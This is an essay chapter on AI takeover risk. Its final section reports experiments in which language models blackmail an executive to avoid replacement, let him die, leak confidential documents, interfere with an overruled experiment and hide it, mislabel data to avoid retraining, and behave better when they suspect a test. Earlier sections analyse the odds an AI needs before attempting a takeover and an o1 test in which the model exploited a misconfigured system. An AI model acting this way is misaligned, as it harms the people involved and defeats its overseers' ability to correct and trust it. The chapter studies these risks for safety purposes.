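Yudkowsky wrote the essay to rebut a different hope, that a superintelligence wouldn't bother with Earth because the solar system is so big. He supposes that it surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would mean giving up about 0.000000045 percent of the sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Nor could the stranger sell Arnault a cookie for $77, even if Arnault badly wanted one, because he can buy cookies for less elsewhere.

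This argument is convincing for an AI that wants as much energy as possible and doesn't care about people. Yudkowsky expects at least one AI to want that much, because companies make money from systems that don't give up. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system on the network, started a new copy of the program and made it print the secret file. Like Cappelen and colleagues, he expects that if an AI went off to live by itself, its makers would build another.

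But an AI can persist at a task without having an unlimited appetite. Once o1 had the file, it had what the test required. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build a hardworking one to save itself effort. That is possible, but the lazy AI might also see that the hardworking one would be a nuisance to it.

Others reply that an AI might care about people very slightly. If it has a great many preferences, at least one might favour human survival, and training would probably not remove a preference that has almost no downside. Yudkowsky's own figures show how little energy would keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. One trillionth of the Sun's output is several hundred times that, though only about 1/450 of the sunlight that Earth receives. People might survive indoors on it, but the oceans would freeze.

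Yudkowsky points out that there are far more things to care about than there are shares of the budget. If Arnault gave $77 each to random causes, he would run out of money after about two billion of them, and would probably never reach any particular one. But an AI trained on human writing wouldn't acquire its preferences at random. People are the main subject of that writing, so some concern for them seems much more likely than concern for an arbitrary object. Byrnes and his commenter disagreed about how much of that concern would remain in a superintelligence.

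### Legal rights for AIs

People would be safer if an AI had to buy their land instead of taking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose to bring this about by giving AIs the same rights as corporations to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Salib is a legal scholar, and Goldstein is a philosopher who co-wrote *AI Survival Stories*.

Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete it. If the AI shares 40 percent of the company's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the company has good reason to replace it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first, and so do people who foresee the attack. Salib and Goldstein give the following payoffs.

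| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people each score more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack.

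A court can enforce smaller bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if trades are too infrequent, even an endless series of them would not be worth enough to secure peace. If next year's income counts for 90% as much as this year's, a hundred trades a year, continued forever, are worth only about 2,850, while a thousand a year are worth about 28,500. They expect billions of agreements, so their conclusion may well hold, but peace would depend on frequent trade.

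Even with a lot of trade, the best response to an attack is still to attack. A side that expects war gets a payoff of 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading. Rights therefore give a side reason to keep the peace only if it trusts the other side to do the same.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. But this evidence is about groups of people who could not replace each other with machines.

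Salib and Goldstein accept that their plan fails if people have nothing left to sell. They think that point could come later than many expect, because robots may remain clumsy at delicate work and AIs trained on human writing might prefer that humans do some things. They designed the plan for "moderately powerful" systems, which have some chance of defeating people but a real risk of losing. A superintelligence certain to win might need nothing from people.

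*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a reason for loyalty that doesn't depend on human labour. It proposes that AIs own their computing resources and their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, and argues that the same law would protect AIs from one another. But AIs could agree to respect one another's property and still take ours. Their best reason not to might be reputation. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian on the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated merchants' wealth and made foreigners reluctant to trade with Portugal. An AI that robbed people might similarly frighten its other partners, though the harm to trade didn't stop the Inquisition from confiscating more.

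Some experts worry that giving AIs legal rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights often conflict and the law already has ways to balance them, so an emergency shutdown would be at least as safe and feasible as it would be without AI rights. This may be right about the law, but an AI that expects to lose in court would still have a reason to resist shutdown.

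### How good the odds have to be

An AI with property and trading partners has something to lose, so it should demand better odds before it attempts a takeover. Let *W* be the value of winning, *F* the value of failing and *C* the value of continuing to cooperate. With a chance *p* of success, an attempt is worth *pW* + (1 − *p*)*F*. This is more than *C* if

p > (C − F)/(W − F).

With *W* = 100 and *F* = 0, an AI that values cooperation at 30 needs more than a 30 percent chance of success, and one that values it at 95 needs more than a 95 percent chance. The system in the first section, which valued failure at −20 and cooperation at 30, had a threshold of 50/120, or about 42 percent.

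If an AI expects its owner to delete it anyway, cooperating is worth no more to it than a failed rebellion, so the threshold is zero. Harsher punishments for rebellion do little to deter an AI that already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein use this point to argue for giving AIs rights, since a court can fine an AI only if the AI has money.

How much people would have to offer depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants to prove a particular theorem might get 95 percent of what it wants by renting computers. One that wants as many paperclips as possible might value the whole solar system at 100 and a rented factory at 0.001, so its threshold would be 0.001 percent. People could not plausibly offer this AI anything close to the value of winning.

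Under the same formula, caution is more likely to restrain a moderately powerful AI than a superintelligence. An AI with a 99 percent chance of success would attempt a takeover even if it valued cooperation at 95.

### A world that might be a test

Even a superintelligence might be unsure whether its world is real. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests telling AIs that they may be inside a simulation that tests their benevolence, so that they always behave as if somebody were watching.

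Suppose an AI would have a 99 percent chance of taking over in the real world, but any attempt inside a test would fail. It values winning at 100, failing at 0, and cooperating at 95, whether or not it is in a test. If it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is in a test, its overall chance of success is 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. An attempt is then worth about 94, less than cooperating, so the AI holds back. If it values cooperating at only 30, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of a test is at least about 70 percent. The possibility of a test therefore restrains an AI most when it has little to gain from a takeover.

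Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a plan for AIs that can't be satisfied with so little. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should run many convincing simulations of societies like ours. Whenever an AI takes over a simulated society but permanently commits itself to leaving people alive and free on Earth, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. An AI that harms people gets at most a server to run on.

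An AI that takes over our world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. An AI that wants only planets should spare people if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. It also has to commit to sparing people before it becomes clever enough to tell the difference.

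Nate Soares objected that humanity's chance of ever building a safe superintelligence may be so small that an AI could ignore it. He also thought that successful descendants might prefer to use their planets for themselves. Matolcsi doesn't believe the chance is that small, and he says he would put some of his own resources toward the simulations. A few people like him would be enough, because the reward is tiny compared with the resources of a civilization spread through space.

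A harder problem is that the AI has to guess what the simulators want. Soares saw no particular reason to expect them to reward kindness to humans. Matolcsi answers that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason to simulate Earth as unfriendly AIs would. He also says he published the proposal partly so that a future AI could read it. This gives the AI some evidence of what the simulators want, but the evidence is weak because the people making the promise don't yet have any planets to give.

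Matolcsi's plan also begins after the AI has taken over. The AI keeps control of the world and prevents anyone from building a rival. People live freely on Earth only because the AI has committed to letting them.

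## Mathematics, persuasion and research as tests of whether skill stays in formal domains

Nobody needs to bargain with an AI unless it is able to take over. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine ever will be, but a more common doubt today is based on how companies train their models. AI systems have become very good at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as proofs and code. They are weaker at tasks where nobody can quickly tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a takeover would involve many of these. On this view, an AI could surpass every living mathematician at mathematics and still be no better than a mathematician at governing.

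Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same successes. The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh, writing in Arab News, treats AI proofs as early signs of superintelligence, though he thinks a superintelligence might be kind. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* predicts that a machine that can do human-level science will be good at other things too. Human brains, after all, can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it.

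The human example is good evidence that intelligence can spread from one kind of task to another. But our ancestors' brains evolved to deal with food, weather and other people, and skill at formal subjects came later as a by-product. The closed-domain argument is about whether skill spreads in the other direction, from formal subjects such as mathematics to practical ones such as politics.

### How a program's score trains a model

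A verifiable reward is a training score that a program can compute, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to predict text and have it write several solutions to a programming exercise. A program runs the tests on each solution and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm compares each score with the average for that exercise, then adjusts the model to make above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. If 2 of 8 solutions pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. The developers repeat this with many exercises.

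If all eight solutions fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing. If the model solves a hard problem 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. In a thousand attempts, it is more than 99.99 percent. So hard problems become useful for training only if someone can grade a huge number of mostly bad answers.

A computer can grade code and mathematics problems with a known numerical answer. Long written proofs are harder to grade. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that in June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted AI could yet solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems in real time. He pointed out that nobody could employ enough people to grade such proofs. A plan to reduce street crime would be even harder to grade.

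A month after Tao's remark, OpenAI said that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on an olympiad-style test, enough for a gold medal. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without mathematical software, and OpenAI described it as a general reasoning model. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher said the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI gave few details, so outsiders couldn't tell how much the method still depended on answers a program can check.

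### How much of the mathematics anyone has checked

By 2026 the companies had moved on from competition problems, which have known answers, to unsolved ones. In February OpenAI attempted all ten problems in First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. After experts reviewed the attempts, the company said at least five were probably correct, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. The experts had also found a mistake in a proof OpenAI had been confident about. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that checking the answers was surprisingly difficult. Some of the errors were ones no human who understood the terminology would make.

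In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove it, said he was impressed.

OpenAI followed this in August with ten more results, each with a proof that a computer can check. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success. Specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The proofs could still be correct, but the model had done less of the work than OpenAI's announcement suggested.

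The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems and grouped the results it considered significant into 372 families. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published no result for more than nine in ten of the problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a 1940s problem about operator algebras.

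OpenAI supplied proofs of some results in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can verify every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have such a proof. The title's count of 719 excludes three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew the day after the release, when someone found a sign error. OpenAI also revised fourteen others.

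Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. If a translator accidentally limits a conjecture about all even numbers to those below 100, Lean will accept a correct proof of the narrower statement. Lean also can't check whether a result is new or valuable.

News reports disagree about whether anyone independent has confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed them, while International Business Times Australia says the group has not endorsed them. The second account seems more likely, since the group advised OpenAI on how to publish and few people could have reviewed 722 manuscripts by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said claims that a single agent solved these problems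 in one go should be considered unverified until outsiders can use the model. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which doesn't affect whether they are correct.

AI has become very strong in mathematics, as the closed-domain argument holds, even if many of the October claims fail. These results also count against Landgrebe and Smith's strict prediction that machines can't handle sequences missing from their training material, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in that material. But people chose the 4,000 problems, so the results are little evidence of whether a model could do the less formal part of mathematics, which is deciding which questions deserve an answer.

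### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

Persuasion has no formal rules, so the closed-domain argument implies that AI should be weak at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the team work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

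In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

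| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, averaged eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

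The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it only tied with the coached group. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and accurate claims worked about as well as inaccurate ones.

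This is strong evidence against the idea that AI skill stays in formal domains. Even the slowed-down AI matched some of the best debaters in the world, and outside an experiment nobody would have to slow it down. The AI had a similar advantage in the fourth experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

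When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked about Save the Children gave no more than the control group when they got a new bonus about four and a half months later. An AI trying to govern by persuasion would have to keep talking to people, and the study didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

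The setting was also easier than politics because the participants had agreed to listen, the topic was fixed, and nobody argued for the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may be more easily persuaded by someone they already know and trust.

The study also shows how an open-ended skill can become partly checkable. A change in someone's rating is a number that a developer could use as a reward. That reward would teach a model to change minds, whether or not the model was right. The researchers withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with results could help someone train a more persuasive model.

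### Two rejected papers

The closed-domain argument fits the evidence on research tasks much better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

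One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables stops resembling earlier data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for computing. It could search the web, run experiments and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Only one software bug needed a human to fix it. The researchers had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

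The papers themselves were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, some close to the original authors' own, but gave up on the best ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few warning signals from inside the table model, found they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

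Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and exceeded the conference's page limit.

Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Its reviews included many of the flaws that the human experts later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide a training reward for research, which might lead to quick progress. But both papers deserved rejection, so a tool that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and a model rewarded for getting papers past that tool might learn to write bad papers that it would accept.

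Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew an AI had written them, and they had spent months on the same questions, so they might have preferred their own approach. A run of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions went wrong in much the same way. Most people couldn't write an acceptable paper for this conference in six days either, so the test doesn't show that the agents were worse than an ordinary person. But the agents were bad at knowing when an approach had failed and how much time was left, and a long plan to take power would also depend on knowing both.

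### A shop that stopped losing money

Running a shop mixes the two kinds of task. Profit is easy to measure, but customers bargain, joke and cheat. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and the evaluation firm Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) describes the shop as a mini-fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment.

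The first results, published in June 2025, fitted the closed-domain argument well. The AI shopkeeper lost money and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. It could presumably calculate a profitable price, but it was bad at refusing requests for discounts.

By December the shop was making money, and Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared as the project expanded to New York and London. By then the shopkeeper had a newer model and better tools, including customer-tracking software, so the profits don't show how much the model's own judgement had improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* says that legal problems and manipulation by customers were still significant obstacles.

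Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, which scores a model by its vending business's final balance. Developers can run a simulation thousands of times and use that balance as a reward, so shopkeeping could become a trained skill like programming. But a model might learn to exploit simulated customers and still fail when a group of real customers tries to get free goods from it.

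The shop is therefore only weak evidence for the closed-domain argument. The argument is right about where the first shopkeeper failed, but within six months better models and tools had fixed enough of the problem for the shop to make a profit.

### Code runs things outside the computer

Even if an AI were skilled only in formal domains, it might still affect the world outside them. A chess move changes nothing outside the game. Code is just as formal, since a computer follows it exactly, but banks use it to record who owns what, grid operators to control the electricity supply, and telephone companies to connect calls. Someone who can change a bank's software without permission may be able to move money without understanding anything about the bank's customers.

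Computer security also suits training with verifiable rewards, because a program can often check whether an attempt to break into a test system succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute's results from 2026 show that the length of security tasks leading models can complete by themselves is growing quickly.

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, protects bank transfers and private messages. Willison mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 running a Claude model to look for cryptographic weaknesses, and that it found some. Many published weaknesses never lead to a practical attack. But a model could search for one using only pure mathematics, and the result could still affect people who had never heard of it.

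An AI that shut down a country's banks would be far from ruling it, because people could disconnect machines and fall back on paper records. But an AI that was excellent at code and hopeless at politics could still use its skill to help with a takeover, because it could buy the skills it lacked. It could steal money, as Omohundro expected of his chess robot, and pay lobbyists, lawyers or guards. They would supply the judgement about people, perhaps without knowing who employed them. The AI would still need to choose competent people and notice if they were cheating it, and the first Project Vend shopkeeper would probably have done both badly.

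### Keeping a machine ignorant of people

Some researchers have considered deliberately keeping AI skill within formal domains. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a model, to make sure it never reasoned about anything else. Such a model might cure diseases or design new materials, but it would be much worse at deceiving people because it would lack a detailed picture of human behaviour.

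Ramana Kumar and Garrabrant argue for this kind of ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine that an AI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and that people inspect the design and like it. If the AI knows nothing about people, its design probably looks good because it is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI has found something that will impress the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who studies old exams instead of the subject. The higher the student's score, the less the teacher can learn from it about what the student knows.

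They also worry about bugs, such as the one wrong sign in the goal of Carey's robot. With the same fault, a puzzle-solving machine may leave puzzles unsolved, but a machine that knows in detail what people value could use that knowledge to bring about what they most want to avoid.

It would be hard to keep a machine this ignorant of people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them, and practical problems contain much more. A train timetable shows when people sleep and go to work. Software reveals even more. For example, a password-reset page that asks for a mother's maiden name reveals something about families, memory and trust. So programming, the formal subject that gives a machine the most direct influence over the world, is also one of the hardest to teach without teaching the machine about people.

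Supervision can also teach a model about people. A proof checker gives it almost no information about them, but if humans also grade the model's reasoning, as they might to catch dangerous thoughts, the model can learn what those humans notice and miss. Developers would have to choose between monitoring the model closely and keeping it ignorant of its human overseers.

Another gap, according to Hubinger, is that a model could think only about its permitted subjects and still build a second model that thinks beyond them. He also expects the best possible STEM AI to have the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Such an AI could compete with people for electricity without understanding them, and no concern for them would hold it back.

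Companies have mostly used models that learn from human writing. OpenAI's mathematical models, for example, are general-purpose language models. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. To do the same for all of science, developers would have to give up the human writing from which today's models learn most of what they know.

They would also give up many customers, since a STEM AI couldn't answer a complaint or negotiate a contract. It also couldn't help make other AIs safe for people, because that work requires thinking about people. Hubinger fears that a STEM AI's inventions could make powerful AI easier to build without making it safer.

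A later proposal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls "Scientist AI", lets the machine know about people and tries to remove its goals instead. It would answer questions only by estimating how likely things are, and could not choose answers for the effects they would have. It would need to understand that people lie, to distinguish what someone said from what was true. But a person could still ask it which of a thousand plans for seizing power was most likely to work, and then carry out that plan.

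## Experiments in which harming people would serve a model's goal

A machine would have no reason of its own to hurt anyone unless it had goals. Companies sell agents that pursue goals, so researchers can test what an agent does when harming a person would serve its goal. Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025.

In the experiment, a language model could read all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and send its own. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace it with a newer model, and that Johnson was having an affair. It also learned that the other decision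 makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

The researchers tested 16 models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They counted an email as blackmail only if another model classified it as a threat and a text search found the right address and threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed Johnson at least some of the time.

In a more extreme scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Willison's post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, reproduces the results for ten models, each based on 100 runs. Six of these models also have published blackmail rates.

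| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Let the executive die |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Of the other four models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 let him die in 93 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22 percent, GPT-4.5 in 7 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest blackmail rate in the table and the highest rate of letting him die, so a model's behaviour in one scenario was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

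The models mostly caused harm only when they had something to gain. When the researchers removed the threats to the model and its mission from the blackmail scenario, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. In the server room scenario, the researchers left out any model that cancelled more than 1 percent of alerts when it had nothing to gain from Johnson's death. In a third scenario, all 16 models sometimes leaked a military contractor's confidential documents because the company's plans conflicted with their mission, even when nobody threatened to replace them.

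### Models that knew it was wrong

Some models recognised that blackmail was wrong and did it anyway. In written reasoning quoted by VentureBeat, Grok 3 Beta called the plan "risky and unethical" but possibly the most effective way to force a delay. Dung had argued that a machine could judge moral questions correctly without acting on its judgement, and this looks like an example. However, in a follow-up to the study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted.

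The researchers also tried telling the models not to do it. The instructions, quoted by The Decoder, included "Do not jeopardize human safety" and an order not to use people's personal affairs as leverage. VentureBeat reports that in one case they reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 percent of runs. A model that still blackmails someone in more than a third of runs isn't safe to leave alone with a company's email. A real company could also have a person or another program check the model's emails before they went out, a safeguard the experiment left out.

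Many people object that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers largely agree. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they called the server-room scenario "extremely contrived" and said they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model assumes that a detail is there to be used. The emails put the affair and the shutdown close together, so a model might have assumed that it was supposed to use the affair to prevent the shutdown.

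This objection has experimental support. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Gomez gave ten models an independently run channel for raising concerns. The blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 percent. So most of these models will complain rather than threaten someone if they can. That is reassuring about office assistants, which usually have someone to complain to, but less so about a system whose goal conflicts with human control itself, because complaining might not achieve that goal.

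In 2025 Anthropic knew of no such behaviour outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues have since described one case, in which a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but nobody had designed the situation to leave the agent without alternatives.

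### Pursuing a goal or playing a part

In most of the blackmail runs, the model could have reasoned, like Russell's coffee robot, that it couldn't promote American industry if Johnson replaced it. But in one variation, the researchers told the models that the replacement would be better at the job and have the same goals, and some still blackmailed Johnson. Bostrom's argument doesn't predict this, because an agent that cares only about its mission should be willing to hand it to a more capable successor. Some models did say that they distrusted the replacement's intentions, which would be a reason to resist. Others said, as an AI in a film might, that self-preservation was critical.

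In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suggest that Claude treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs, its misbehaviour fell considerably, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026), other researchers reduced GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 65 to 11 percent just by giving it the role of a "principal".

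The role-play objection is therefore probably right about part of the cause, but that doesn't make the behaviour harmless, since an agent with a real email account can ruin someone's life while playing a villain. The cause does matter for predicting what later systems will do. If models resist shutdown because they have read too many stories about rebellious machines, developers can train them on better ones, but that may not be enough if models resist because staying on helps with almost any task.

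### The models of 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter version of Kutasov and colleagues' report, states that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tried the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on several models and found no harmful acts in 48 attempts. With so few attempts, a true rate of 6 percent would still produce no harmful acts about one time in twenty.

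A model can also get a perfect score by learning to behave well only in situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader set of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

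Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In one scenario, an AI had objected on ethical grounds to an experiment at an AI company, and the project's head had overruled it. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs, but all ten sometimes interfered openly without permission.

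Another scenario tested whether models would help someone else do harm. A founder who was closing his company asked the AI to alter records that could be evidence against him. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so once and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never. In a few runs, GPT-5.5 instead warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

The Claude models did worse when they had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case, the other AI had refused for ethical reasons, for example because the work involved mass surveillance, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent when the training would encourage refusals. A stricter definition of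 the labels removed most of these errors, and the Claude models usually gave no label when they had that option.

In the grading test and the AI company scenario, the models seem to have acted out of concern for something other than themselves. This complicates the hope that a machine that cares about human values will leave decisions to people. A model may override the people in charge because it is confident it knows what is right, much as Neth's assistant booked the hotel without asking.

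These results are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios to particular models, so a model with a low rate may have a weakness they didn't find.

### When a model suspects a test

Researchers can't easily tell whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because it thinks they are watching. In the 2025 study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it decided it was a test. Both rates are well below its original rate of 96 percent, so the question may have made it more careful.

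A difference this large could make tests greatly understate how often a model would blackmail someone in real situations. Suppose a model with these two rates recognises 90 percent of tests and mistakes 5 percent of real situations for tests. It would blackmail someone in about 11 percent of tests (0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 × 55.1) but in about 53 percent of real situations.

This is an obvious worry about the perfect scores of 2026, because the blackmail scenario is now famous. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because they ran most of their training experiments on models that had finished learning from general text before Anthropic published the scenario, so those models couldn't have read about it. The models could still have guessed that such a neatly arranged scenario was a test.

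Models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of AI agents working together in simulated offices, an automated judge flagged 140 of 350 agent roles for this suspicion. One agent noticed an odd detail and wrote that "it might just be a scenario-writing quirk". But a model may mention a test without acting on the suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which examined several Claude models, found that they often raised the possibility, carried on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if everything were real.

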